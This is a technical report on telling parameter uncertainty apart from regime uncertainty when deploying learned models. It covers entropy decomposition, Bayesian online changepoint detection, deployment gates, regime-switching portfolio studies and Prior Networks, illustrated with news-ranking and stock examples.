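# Separating parameter uncertainty from regime uncertainty when deploying learned models

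## Two ways a learned model can be wrong, and what a deployment gate does

A learned model is a program whose parameters, or adjustable numbers, come from fitting past data. Companies use such models to rank items and recommend decisions. A prediction can go wrong because there was too little data to estimate the parameters well, or because the world has changed since the data were collected. Uncertainty quantification, the branch of statistics and machine learning that measures how uncertain predictions are, has methods aimed at both problems. Deployers use the resulting numbers in a gate, which is a rule for when to act on a model's output, scale it back, pass it to a person or ignore it. Much of the practical dispute is about whether one measure of uncertainty is enough for both problems.

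A ranker might order property news for a reader who is looking for a flat. Articles on ordinary homes belong at the top and articles on holiday homes at the bottom, and a few thousand past clicks are plenty to fit that pattern. But her click history includes only three articles on houseboats, two opened and one skipped. She may love houseboats or may have opened those two by accident, so the ranker's score for a new houseboat article is close to a guess, though the rest of its ranking is fine.

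A month later she buys a house and starts planning holidays. The ranker gives the articles exactly the same scores as before, so the whole page is now in the wrong order. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) uses this house purchase as an example of a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. The articles' writing style and mix of topics haven't changed, so an engineer who monitored only the incoming articles wouldn't notice the problem. Her clicks would reveal it, but only after the page has been shown.

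### Noise, parameters and regimes

Even a perfect ranker would misplace some articles, because the same reader may open one on Monday and skip a nearly identical one on Tuesday. This noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, is variation in outcomes that no model could predict from the available inputs. Adding inputs can make some of it predictable. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives an example of two classes that overlap when the data contain one feature and separate cleanly when a second is added. However, a model with more inputs needs more data to fit.

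Parameter uncertainty, as in the houseboat problem, is doubt about which parameter values are right, given limited data from a process that stays fixed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe it as the gap between the trained predictor and the best predictor in the same family of models. More data from that process reduces the gap, and with unlimited data a sound learning method closes it.

The model family may be too narrow, which is called misspecification. A ranker that gives each topic one fixed score cannot represent a reader who likes houseboats only in summer, no matter how many clicks it is trained on. Misspecification is very hard to measure, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede, because doing so would require a probability distribution over model families. People who use large neural networks mostly assume it is negligible because the networks can represent nearly anything. But that flexibility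 increases parameter uncertainty, especially where data are sparse.

A regime is a period or setting in which the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, and regime uncertainty is doubt about whether the regime the model was trained on still holds. The house purchase ended a regime, so even a ranker with perfect parameters and a perfectly chosen model family would have failed after it.

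*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) formally defines covariate shift and concept shift in terms of P(x), the distribution of inputs, and P(y | x), the probability of each outcome given an input. Under covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not. Under concept shift, P(y | x) changes, and in the strict form P(x) stays the same. In the paper's example, the input is a single number. The training inputs cluster around −2 and 2, and the label is almost always 1 above zero and 0 below it. Under covariate shift, the clusters move to −1 and 1 and the rule stays the same. Under concept shift, the clusters stay where they were, but the label is now 1 between −2 and 2 and 0 outside. The old rule now mislabels half of each cluster, so a classifier that was almost always right becomes wrong about half the time, even though a histogram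 of its inputs is unchanged.

Under these definitions, covariate shift does not change the regime. If the news portal launches a houseboat supplement, the reader's tastes stay the same, but every day the ranker now has to score the kind of article for which its parameters are least well determined. Parameter uncertainty therefore affects many more of its rankings. Real changes often mix the two forms of shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues (2012) set the mixed case aside because they considered it impossible to solve.

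### What the Bayesian average leaves out

Bayesian statistics deals with parameter uncertainty by keeping many parameter settings in play. Start with a prior, which gives each setting θ a probability before any data come in. Multiply it by the likelihood, the probability of the data D under that setting, and rescale so that the total is 1. The result is the posterior, p(θ | D). To predict the outcome y for a new input x, average the predictions of all the settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

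p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

*Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) labels the first factor under the integral aleatoric and the second epistemic, the usual umbrella term for uncertainty due to missing knowledge. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a neural network, so practitioners average the outputs from a handful of parameter settings. One common way to get these settings is to train several networks separately, as an ensemble. A single network is the extreme case, with all the weight on one setting.

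A predictive distribution alone cannot reveal whether doubt comes from chance or from ignorance, because averaging over the possibilities loses that information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show this with a coin. Someone who knows the coin is fair gives heads a probability of 1/2, and so does someone who has no idea of its bias and spreads belief evenly over every bias from 0 to 1.

A bigger omission is that the formula doesn't refer to time. The likelihood scores all past observations under the same θ, and the prediction applies that θ to the next case. Hüllermeier and Waegeman ask what happens if somebody replaces the coin.

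After 1,000 tosses with 900 heads, starting from a uniform prior, the posterior for the coin's bias centres on 0.90 with a standard deviation of about 0.01. If someone then swaps in a coin that lands heads one time in ten, the predicted probability of heads for the next toss is still 0.90. After 100 tosses of the new coin, 10 of them heads, the posterior centres on 0.83, a bias that neither coin has, and its standard deviation is still about 0.01. This happens because the calculation assumes that a single bias produced all 1,100 tosses. The plain average does not allow for a swap, though a modeller can add that possibility to the model, as change-point methods do.

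A change in conditions may or may not show up as epistemic uncertainty. If the new inputs look unlike the old ones, parameter settings that agreed on the training data may give different predictions, which increases epistemic uncertainty. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, point out that the Bayesian framework treats mismatch between training and test data as part of model uncertainty in this way. They doubt that the predictions will reliably differ, because it is hard to choose a prior and an approximation that make them differ in a network with tens of millions of parameters. If the new inputs look like the old ones, the settings still agree, and epistemic uncertainty doesn't increase even though conditions have changed.

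### Splitting the entropy

The standard way to recover what the average loses is to compare the members of an ensemble with one another. Shannon entropy measures the spread of a probability distribution. For two classes with probabilities p and 1 − p it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which runs from 0 bits for a certain outcome to 1 bit for an even chance. The decomposition is

total entropy = average member entropy + mutual information

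where the total is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The mutual information is how much the outcome would be expected to reveal about which member is right. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities, and it serves as a measure of ensemble disagreement. Here it is for two classes, in bits:

| Members' probability for class A | Average | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
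|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half 0.9, half 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| All 0.95, labels as in training | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| All 0.95, labels swapped since training | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same average and the same total. In the first, every member predicts roughly even odds, and more data of the same kind would not help. In the second, the members' predictions conflict, and more data might resolve the conflict. The decomposition separates these two cases, as it was designed to do.

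The bottom two rows match in every column. But if 0.95 was the right probability in training, the favoured class is correct 95% of the time in one row and 5% in the other. The average log loss is 0.29 bits in the first case and about 4.1 bits in the second. More ensemble members trained on the old data would also predict 0.95.

Even for parameter uncertainty, the split is only an estimate. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that people want to know how far the total entropy would fall after unlimited new data, and that with a finite sample the mutual information can be a poor guide to this. In the second row, if the true frequency of class A were 0.5, a value that neither camp predicts, unlimited data would leave the total at 1 bit, so none of the 0.53 bits of mutual information would be reducible. The paper suggests reading the mutual information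 as an approximate measure of how much parameter uncertainty would fall in the short run, which is still useful for choosing which data to collect next.

### One word, several meanings

Many papers call the mutual information "epistemic uncertainty", but the literature uses both that term and "model uncertainty" inconsistently. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares the usage of physicists and machine-learning researchers, uses "epistemic uncertainty" for uncertainty about parameters after training. *Modelling of measuring systems* (2024) includes shift and drift in the data among the sources of epistemic uncertainty. Malinin and Gales reserve "model uncertainty" for the parameters and add "distributional uncertainty" for mismatched data, which their prior networks represent with a separate term. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use "model uncertainty" for misspecification, whereas Gawlikowski,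 Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, use it to cover training errors, poor network structure and unfamiliar samples.

The terms for change are used no more consistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one paper that defined covariate shift as a change in P(y | x), the reverse of the usual sense. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026), a preprint about a stock ranker, uses "epistemic" for both of the things a deployer most needs to tell apart, doubt about a single stock's score and the failure of the whole ranking after the market changes.

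The rest of this report uses "parameter uncertainty" and "regime uncertainty" as defined above. "Epistemic uncertainty" covers both, and the term appears mainly where an author uses it. Malinin and Gales's "distributional uncertainty" concerns unfamiliar inputs, so it is closer to covariate shift than to concept shift.

### Two levels of gate

The source of a model's uncertainty can matter when the deployer is able to refuse, wait or get more information, and a gate creates those options. If the deployer must act on every prediction immediately, the source may not matter. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report this as a common Bayesian argument, and it is a fair one. Declining to act is called abstention, and it can apply to one prediction or to all of a model's predictions for a time.

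Most research on abstention considers one input at a time, as Sanderink observes, but a trading firm faces two decisions. Sanderink's earlier preprint, *When Alpha Breaks* (2026), describes them as which positions need caution and whether the strategy should trade at all. For the news ranker, the same two decisions are whether the houseboat article should go near the top today and whether anyone should be using the ranker today.

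Parameter uncertainty about one item calls for a small, local response. The portal can move the houseboat article down a few places, or show it deliberately to learn from the click. Either way, the other articles stay where they are, and the next hundred houseboat clicks will reduce the uncertainty.

None of this helps after the house purchase. More clicks from the old regime would only narrow the posterior around the wrong answer. Shrinking each decision helps little, because a smaller bet in the wrong direction still loses, and here all the bets lose on the same day. The portal has to stop using the ranker, retrain it on clicks made since the purchase, or hand the page to an editor. Those clicks take time to accumulate, so until there are enough to retrain on, the portal has to choose one of the other two options. Collecting data can help with both parameter and regime uncertainty, but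 after a regime change the data have to come from the new regime.

Confusing the levels causes mistakes in both directions. A deployer who shuts the ranker down over one strange article discards a page of good predictions. Gama and colleagues similarly warn against mistaking a one-off outlier for drift. A deployer who has only a per-item gate, set to trip on ensemble disagreement, will let the whole upside-down page through.

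### Scoring a gate

Suppose the ranker would do badly on 30 of 100 days if it ran on all of them. A gate switches it off on 40 days, including 24 of the bad ones. The abstention rate is 40%. Counting bad days as the positive class, precision is the share of switched-off days that were bad, 24 out of 40 or 60%, and recall is the share of bad days that were switched off, 24 out of 30 or 80%. The baseline for both figures is a gate that picks 40 days at random, which would average 30% precision and 40% recall.

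The choice of positive class changes the numbers. If good days are the positive class and "switched on" is the call, the same gate has 90% precision, since 54 of its 60 active days were good. In the stock-ranker evidence, Sanderink's February preprint gives 80% precision at the threshold for trading, which reads as the share of traded dates that went well. The July preprint gives the same 80% as "bad-day precision", which is a different quantity.

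Precision and recall also depend on where the deployer sets the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on how rare the positive cases are. Malinin and Gales tested how well an ordinary network's low confidence predicted its mistakes, the positive class, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The AUROC was 0.924, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which does reflect rarity, was 0.487 because only 8% of the network's answers were mistakes. A reviewer checking the low-confidence answers would spend much of the time confirming correct ones.

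## Bayesian models with separate posteriors for parameters and regimes

The plain Bayesian average fails after a coin swap because it treats every toss as coming from a coin with the same bias. The remedy is to let the bias change at unknown times and to estimate, after each toss, how long the current bias has held. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, gave an exact method for updating this estimate with each observation. Fearnhead and Liu independently developed the same calculation that year, according to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013).

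Adams and MacKay divide a series of observations into stretches, which correspond to regimes. Within a stretch, the observations are independent draws from a distribution with fixed parameters. At a change point, the parameters take new values that are independent of the old ones. The run length is the number of observations since the last change. The hazard rate, H, is the probability that a change follows an observation, and the user has to choose it. In the simplest version, H is constant. If H is 1%, the expected wait for the next change is 100 observations, however long the current run has lasted.

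### The run-length calculation

The algorithm keeps a list of possible run lengths. Each has a weight, and each has its own posterior over the parameters, which uses only the observations inside that run. When a new outcome arrives, the update has five steps:

1. Predictive probability: for each run length r, find the probability π(r) of the new outcome, averaged over that run's parameter posterior.
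2. Growth: multiply each weight by π(r) and by 1 − H. The result is the weight of a run one observation longer.
3. Change: multiply each weight by π(r) and by H, and add up the products. The sum is the weight of run length zero, meaning that a new regime starts with the next observation.
4. Normalisation: divide every weight by the total, so that they add up to 1.
5. Parameter update: add the new outcome to the parameter posterior of each run, and give the run of length zero the original prior.

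Two posteriors come out of this. One is p(r | D), the distribution over how long ago the present regime began. The other is p(θ | r, D), the distribution over the parameters if the regime began that long ago. To predict the next outcome, the algorithm averages over both:

p(y | D) = Σᵣ p(r | D) ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ | r, D) dθ

The integral is the Bayesian average from the previous section, restricted to the data of one run, and the sum adds the dependence on time which that average lacks. If nine of the first ten tosses after the coin swap land tails, the probability of a swap passes 99% even with a hazard of one in 10,000, while the plain posterior still centres on 0.89.

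The list of run lengths grows by one entry with each observation. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least probable run lengths once their combined probability falls below a threshold such as one in 10,000, which keeps the average computation per step constant.

With a constant hazard H, growth and change split the same total in the proportions 1 − H and H, so the probability of run length zero is always H, whatever the data. A gate set to trigger on a spike in that probability will never do so. The evidence of a change appears one step later, in the weights of short runs, so the gate should sum those weights.

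### Five bad days

Suppose the news portal counts a day as a hit if the reader opens one of the ranker's top three articles. The ranker gets 40 hits in 50 days, then misses five days in a row.

With a uniform prior and no allowance for change, the posterior for the hit rate has a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.056 after the first 50 days. After the five misses, the mean is 0.72 and the standard deviation is 0.059. The standard deviation hardly changes because it measures how precisely the data determine one fixed rate, and 55 days of data do that about as precisely as 50.

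Now set the hazard at 1% a day. To keep the arithmetic short, compare only two histories, one with no change and one with a change just before the first miss. If nothing changed, the five misses have probability

11/52 × 12/53 × 13/54 × 14/55 × 15/56 ≈ 0.00079

Each fraction is the predictive probability of a miss, which under a uniform prior is the number of past misses plus one, divided by the number of past days plus two. After a change the counts restart from nothing, and the same five misses have probability

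1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 = 1/6

That is 212 times as large. The prior odds of a change were 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are 212 to 99, or a probability of 68%.

| Misses in a row | Mean hit rate, no change | Standard deviation, no change | Probability of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.056 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.057 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.058 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.058 | 18% |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.059 | 41% |
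| 5 | 0.72 | 0.059 | 68% |

The full algorithm also considers other dates for the change. Allowing for a single change before any one of the five misses raises the total to about 74%.

### Turning the two numbers into a gate

Each morning the portal chooses between the ranker's page and an editor's. Suppose a hit scores +1, a miss scores −1, and the editor's page scores 0. The ranker is then worth using if its chance of a hit tomorrow is above one half.

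After five misses, that chance is 0.72 if the regime hasn't changed and 1/7, or 0.14, if it has. Weighting these by 32% and 68% gives 0.33, so the gate turns the ranker off. After four misses, the same calculation gives 0.502, which is barely enough to keep the ranker on. A portal that relied on the plain posterior would keep using the ranker until it had missed 30 days in a row.

The portal can use the standard deviation separately, to decide how much of the page the ranker gets. It might give the ranker the whole page when the standard deviation for the current run is 0.10 or less, and half the page otherwise. This rule would have allowed the full page throughout the bad week, so it could not have served as the alarm. The rule becomes useful when the portal retrains the ranker and brings it back. A new run under a uniform prior starts with a standard deviation of 0.29, and 12 hits in 15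 days bring it down to 0.10. During those two weeks, the probability of another change may be tiny while the hit rate is still poorly known, so half a page is a reasonable compromise.

The decision to shut the gate used only the blended 0.33, which agrees with the Bayesian argument that the source of uncertainty doesn't matter to someone who must act immediately. Separating parameter uncertainty from regime uncertainty matters for what the portal does next. It should keep the old clicks if the hit rate is just poorly estimated, and set them aside if the regime has probably changed.

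The posteriors can also guide choices without an on-off switch. In Thompson sampling, a program draws one parameter setting at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* combines this method with the run-length posterior. If the ranker drew a run length before each choice, about two thirds of its choices after the fifth miss would come from the nearly blank posterior of the new run, and it would try articles it had long ranked low.

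### What the alarm depends on

The 68% depends heavily on the hazard rate. With a hazard of 0.1% a day, the same five misses give 18%, and with 5% they give 92%. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) explicitly treats the constant hazard as a sensitivity setting. *Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) considers a constant hazard good enough for most applications, while *Predictive change point detection for heterogeneous data* (2023) warns that very small hazard rates make accurate prediction difficult. Two changes of taste in three years are too few to estimate a portal's hazard rate with any precision. In practice, the deployer chooses the rate according to how many false alarms they will accept in exchange for a faster response.

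The prior for the new regime matters just as much and is easier to overlook. A uniform prior allows hit rates close to zero, which fit a string of misses very well, but a broken ranker might be no better than a coin flip. If a change always meant a hit rate of exactly one half, the five misses would have probability 1/32 after a change, and the posterior probability of a change would be 29%. If the prior for the new regime were instead centred on a hit rate of 80%, with the weight of eight hits and two misses, the posterior probability of a change would be under 4%. A deployer who wants this alarm therefore has to decide in advance which hit rates to expect after a failure.

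The calculation also assumes that outcomes within a run are independent. If the true hit rate is 80% and days are independent, five misses in a row occur about once every 3,900 days. But if the reader was ill and opened nothing all week, the calculation counts that one event five times. Overlapping forecasts cause the same problem, because two forecasts of monthly returns made a day apart cover nearly the same days.

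Continuous scores also make the model sensitive to outliers. Suppose a daily score has noise with a standard deviation of 1, the old regime's mean is well established at 0, and the prior for a new regime's mean has a standard deviation of 10. With a 1% hazard, a single reading of 5 raises the probability of a change above 99%. An ordinary reading the next day returns the old regime's probability to about 63%, but a gate with a 50% threshold has already shut. Scoring days as hits or misses limits the effect of an outlier, since one miss can raise the probability of a change only from 1% to about 2%, but it discards the size of the error.

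Robust variants limit the damage in another way. *High-Dimensional Online Change Point Detection with Adaptive Thresholding and Interpretability* (2026) cites a "doubly robust" version built on β-divergences, which replace the ordinary likelihood with a score that gives less weight to extremely improbable observations. This delays the detection of genuine jumps, because the first reading after a jump looks just like an outlier.

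Adams and MacKay demonstrated their changepoint method on 4,050 magnetic readings from a well, daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, and 111 years of British coal-mining disasters, but these demonstrations don't establish how well it works. The paper reports no false-alarm rate, detection delay or comparison with another detector. In the stock example, they held the mean return at zero and let only the variance change, with an expected 250 trading days between changes. They plotted the run-length posterior beside the convictions of two Nixon re-election officials in January 1973, the start of the oil embargo that October and Nixon's resignation in August 1974, leaving the reader to judge the match by eye. In the well data, the predictive variance rises right after a change because the new run contains few observations. A regime change therefore creates parameter uncertainty,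 but only after the algorithm has begun to treat the old data as irrelevant.

The method also needs outcomes. Reader clicks arrive the same day, but the deployer of a stock ranker with a 20-day horizon learns of the first miss 20 trading days late, unless an alarm on early returns gives some warning, as a later section describes. When the gate is shut, the portal gets no outcomes for the ranker's page, because the reader sees the editor's page instead and nobody observes what she would have opened on the ranker's.

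### Monitoring deployed models

Work from 2025 and 2026 has begun to treat the monitoring of deployed models as a change-point problem. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the classical formulation, in which the monitor is designed to raise an alarm soon after the system departs from its baseline while limiting false alarms before then. The paper proposes running change detection on the same calibration scores that check whether a model's stated uncertainty is valid, so that the monitor tracks a property already judged to matter. It also notes that groups of interacting agents may learn or drift in normal use, so a fixed baseline may be the wrong standard for them.

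In practice, the most important choice is what to track. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, divides methods for detecting concept drift into those that follow the error rate and those that compare data distributions. Comparing distributions requires no labels, but the shifts it detects may not affect performance. A run-length posterior has the same weakness if the engineer feeds it inputs instead of outcomes. A later section covers what can be learned from inputs alone.

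In medicine, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues the position in its title and cites Adams and MacKay alongside newer tests for change. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026), which is about refitting models, also cites Adams and MacKay. *Bagel* (2026) speeds up the calculation for linear models by merging posteriors. These works mostly concern how to monitor or retrain. Finance has a longer record of estimating the value of modeling regimes at all.

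### What it costs an investor to ignore regimes

Adams and MacKay's model does not reuse what it learned in earlier regimes. If the reader sells her house and goes back to looking for a flat, the algorithm starts again from the prior. Stock-market studies often use a regime-switching model instead, in which the same few regimes recur and the model keeps what it has learned about each.

In *Is Regime Switching in Stock Returns Important in Portfolio Decisions?*, Tu (2010) built a model of this kind with two regimes, a bull market and a bear market. It accounts for uncertainty about the parameters and about whether a standard three-factor model of stock returns is correct. The factors are the market, the return of small companies over large ones, and the return of cheap "value" stocks over expensive ones. An investor in the model can hold these factors and 25 stock portfolios.

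Tu (2010) describes the computation in the paper's *Electronic Companion*. It alternates between drawing regimes and drawing parameters. It first labels every month bull or bear by a random draw. It then draws each regime's parameters from a posterior that uses only that regime's months, and draws the switching probabilities using the counts of switches. It uses the new parameters to label the months again. Tu ran 20,000 rounds and discarded the first 10,000. The remaining draws represent a joint posterior over regimes and parameters.

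The switching probabilities replace the hazard rate, and the data help determine them, but the prior still has a lot of influence. It centres on a 91.7% chance that a bull market lasts another month and 83.3% for a bear market, which implies average spells of 12 and 6 months. It has as much weight as 480 observed month-to-month transitions, and the sample from July 1963 to February 2006 contains only 511. Tu reports that the results were qualitatively the same under other priors.

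The effect on the portfolio was large. These are the positions per $100 of wealth for an investor who fully trusts the three-factor model and faces no margin requirement:

| Position | Nov 2006, one regime | Nov 2006, two regimes | Oct 2008, one regime | Oct 2008, two regimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 42 | 79 | 33 | −13 |
| Small minus large | 29 | 42 | 28 | 7 |
| Value minus expensive | 88 | 112 | 80 | 49 |

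Between the two dates, the one-regime investor cut her market position by $9. The two-regime investor went from a $79 position to a small bet against the market in the middle of the financial crisis.

Tu expresses the cost of ignoring regimes as a certainty-equivalent loss. For an investor with risk aversion γ, a portfolio with mean return μ and variance σ² is worth the same as a sure return of μ − (γ/2)σ². The loss is the sure return she gives up by holding the portfolio chosen with a one-regime model.

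Rough figures show where such a loss comes from. *Quantifying and Exploiting Long (Bull and Bear) Trends*, by LeCompte, summarises a 2006 draft of Tu's work for investors. In that draft, the market returns 12.9% a year with a volatility of 11.4% in the bull regime, and −11.0% with a volatility of 21.1% in the bear regime. If these are returns above cash, an investor who knows the regime, has Tu's risk aversion of 10 and can hold only cash and the market would put 99% of her wealth into the market in a bull regime and sell short 25% in a bear regime. Under a one-regime model, which averages over the two regimes, she would hold about 20% in the market at all times. She would then lose a little over 4% a year in certainty-equivalent terms in either regime. The actual loss would be smaller, because nobody knows the regime for sure.

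Tu's own estimates of the cost of ignoring regimes are generally above 2% a year and reach 10%. An earlier version, *Is Regime Switching in Stock Returns Important in Asset Allocations?* (Tu, 2008), reports losses above 10% during some downturns. The cost was largely the same whether or not the investor allowed for parameter and model uncertainty, so careful treatment of the parameters did not make up for leaving out the regimes. *Strategic Asset Allocation and Consumption Decisions under Multivariate Regime Switching* (Guidolin and Timmermann, 2005) also found a substantial cost after accounting for parameter uncertainty, although it needed four regimes to describe stocks and bonds together.

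Researchers normally compute a certainty-equivalent loss from the richer model's own means and variances, so it measures only what the investor would give up if that model were right, not money earned on new data. Tu compares a model with regimes to one without them, and the investor merges the parameter and regime posteriors into one set of predicted means and covariances before choosing her portfolio. The study therefore supports representing regimes separately inside the model, but it doesn't test whether a decision-maker gains from seeing separate numbers for parameter and regime uncertainty.

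### Planning for the worst parameters

Tu's investor averages over the possible parameter values. Garlappi, Uppal and Wang (2007), in *Portfolio Selection with Parameter and Model Uncertainty*, studied one who is averse to ambiguity, meaning that she dislikes not knowing the odds. She has many priors instead of one. In practice she draws a confidence interval around each estimated expected return, judges every portfolio by the least favourable returns inside the intervals, and picks the portfolio that does best on that test:

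max over w, min over μ: wᵀμ − (γ/2) wᵀΣw

Here w is the list of portfolio weights, μ the expected returns and Σ their covariance matrix. An orthodox Bayesian would object to the minimum. Kellerer (2019) explains in *Portfolio Optimization and Ambiguity Aversion* that such choices break an axiom of standard expected-utility theory.

With one risky asset, the worst case for a buyer is the bottom of the interval for the asset's expected return above cash, and the worst case for a short seller is the top. If the interval includes zero, neither position is worth taking and the investor stays in cash. If the asset has an estimated return of 5% a year above cash and a volatility of 18%, an investor using a 95% interval needs about 50 years of data before she buys any of it. After 100 years she would hold 4.5% of her wealth in it, compared with 15% for an investor who treats the estimate as exact.

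This gate responds only to parameter uncertainty. The interval is calculated assuming that the expected return was constant throughout the data, so it narrows as data accumulate and may not widen when a bull market ends.

Garlappi and colleagues found that their portfolios were steadier over time than classical and Bayesian ones and had a higher Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its standard deviation) on data not used to choose them. In a master's thesis, Kellerer repeated the test on eight international stock indices, varying the sample length, risk aversion and period, and then on the 30 stocks of the German DAX index. The multi-prior rule again beat the classical portfolio and a Bayesian one. But in most of the tests it did worse than minimising variance or splitting the money equally, neither of which uses expected returns. Kellerer concludes that errors in estimating expected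 returns outweigh the benefits of optimising.

For 25 assets with returns like those of US stocks, an optimiser that relies on sample averages needs roughly 3,000 months (250 years) of data to do better than an equal split.

Regime models face the same problem because they divide the data further. If a third of Tu's 512 months belong to bear markets, the bear-market mean is estimated from about 14 years of returns. At a volatility of 21.1%, the estimate of −11.0% has a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points, which does not include uncertainty about which months belong to bear markets. Even if regimes exist, poor estimates of returns in each one can erase an investor's gain from modeling them.

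The loss is avoidable. *Robust Bayesian*, a study of portfolio choice, tested a cautious rule that averages over many models. The rule significantly outperformed an equal split, rolling windows of recent data and several established corrections for estimation error. It also did best on simulated data in which regimes could switch. These comparisons with simple alternatives are better evidence than a certainty-equivalent loss computed inside one model. But the rule combined caution about parameters with allowance for change, so we can't tell from the results how much each contributed.

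## Classifiers with a separate term for unfamiliar inputs

A change-point model needs outcomes, but an image classifier often has to act long before anyone supplies the correct label. Its deployer can immediately check whether a new image resembles the training images. In 2018, Malinin and Gales proposed Prior Networks, neural classifiers designed to indicate this. They add a level to the Bayesian average to give uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs a separate term.

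### Three layers of probability

The extended average is

P(y | x, D) = ∬ P(y | μ) p(μ | x, θ) p(θ | D) dμ dθ

Here μ is a list of class probabilities, such as 70% cat and 30% dog. P(y | μ) is the chance of each label given that list, and it represents noise. The middle factor, p(μ | x, θ), is a distribution over possible lists for this input. Its width represents distributional uncertainty, which arises because the input is unlike the training data. The last factor, p(θ | D), is the posterior over the network's parameters and represents parameter uncertainty.

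In practice the last factor disappears. To avoid the integral over parameters, Malinin and Gales put all the weight on one trained setting, θ̂, and assume that this is good enough given sufficient data and regularisation:

P(y | x, D) ≈ ∫ P(y | μ) p(μ | x, θ̂) dμ

Using a point estimate of the weights sets parameter uncertainty to zero without measuring it. Ulmer and colleagues note that epistemic uncertainty then can't be estimated from the posterior over the weights, which is how earlier methods estimated it. But the method takes little compute, since one pass through one network gives both the prediction and its uncertainty.

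No layer involves time, so the formula still omits regime uncertainty. A Prior Network at the news portal might flag articles from a new houseboat supplement, but it would not detect that the reader had bought a house.

### Equal odds, different widths

For the middle layer, the network outputs one positive number per class, α₁ to α_K, as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities. Its mean gives class c a probability of α_c/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the parameters, and a larger α₀ makes the distribution narrower. People often read the parameters as counts because someone who starts from a uniform prior and sees 99 examples of each of two classes ends up with parameters (100, 100).

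The entropy decomposition works here with the Dirichlet in place of an ensemble. The mutual information is

MI = −Σ (α_c/α₀) [ln(α_c/α₀) − ψ(α_c + 1) + ψ(α₀ + 1)]

where the sum runs over the classes and ψ is the digamma function. For two classes with the same whole-number parameter a, this reduces to ln 2 minus the sum of the fractions from 1/(a + 1) to 1/(2a). With parameters (1, 1) there is one fraction, 1/2, and the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.5 = 0.193 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With (100, 100) the fractions run from 1/101 to 1/200 and add up to 0.69065, which leaves 0.69315 − 0.69065 = 0.0025 nats.

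Both outputs predict even odds and have the same total entropy, so a gate based on total entropy would treat them alike. A gate set at 0.05 nats of mutual information would stop only the (1, 1) image. That image is unlike anything in training, so the deployer could send it to a person or collect more images like it. The (100, 100) image is familiar but ambiguous, so a sharper photograph would probably help more.

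Ulmer and colleagues show the intended behaviour on measurements of iris flowers. At a point far from all three species in the data, an ensemble of 50 networks leaned toward two of the species, while a single Dirichlet network gave an almost flat distribution.

### Training on outliers

An ordinary classifier already produces numbers that could serve as Dirichlet parameters, but standard training determines only their proportions. Multiplying them all by ten changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss. To control the width, Malinin and Gales trained on familiar and unfamiliar examples together:

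Loss = E_in[KL(sharp target ‖ model)] + E_out[KL(flat target ‖ model)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution matches another. The sharp target puts nearly all the weight on the correct class, with a total α₀ that the user sets by hand (1,000 for handwritten digits and 100 for the CIFAR-10 photographs). The flat target has every parameter equal to 1. No sample covers every input a network might receive, so the authors used synthetic images near the edge of the training data as stand-ins for the digits, and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different objects, for CIFAR-10.

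In *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2019) found a fault in this loss. Suppose a smudged digit could be a 4 or a 9, and half of the training images like it carry each label. With the sharpness set at 100, half of the targets are (101, 1) and half are (1, 101). This direction of the divergence heavily penalises a model for putting little weight where the target puts a lot, so the best single Dirichlet has to spread out to cover both targets. Its parameters are about (0.21, 0.21), which gives a mutual information of 0.46 nats. An outlier with the flat target has only 0.19 nats, so a gate on mutual information would stop the smudged digit before the outlier.

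The fix is to reverse the divergence to KL(model ‖ target). The best Dirichlet for the smudged digit then has parameters (51, 51), the average of the two targets, and its mutual information is 0.005 nats. The change also improved accuracy. Without any auxiliary loss, a Prior Network misclassified 14.7% of CIFAR-10 images with the old loss and 7.5% with the reversed loss, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary network.

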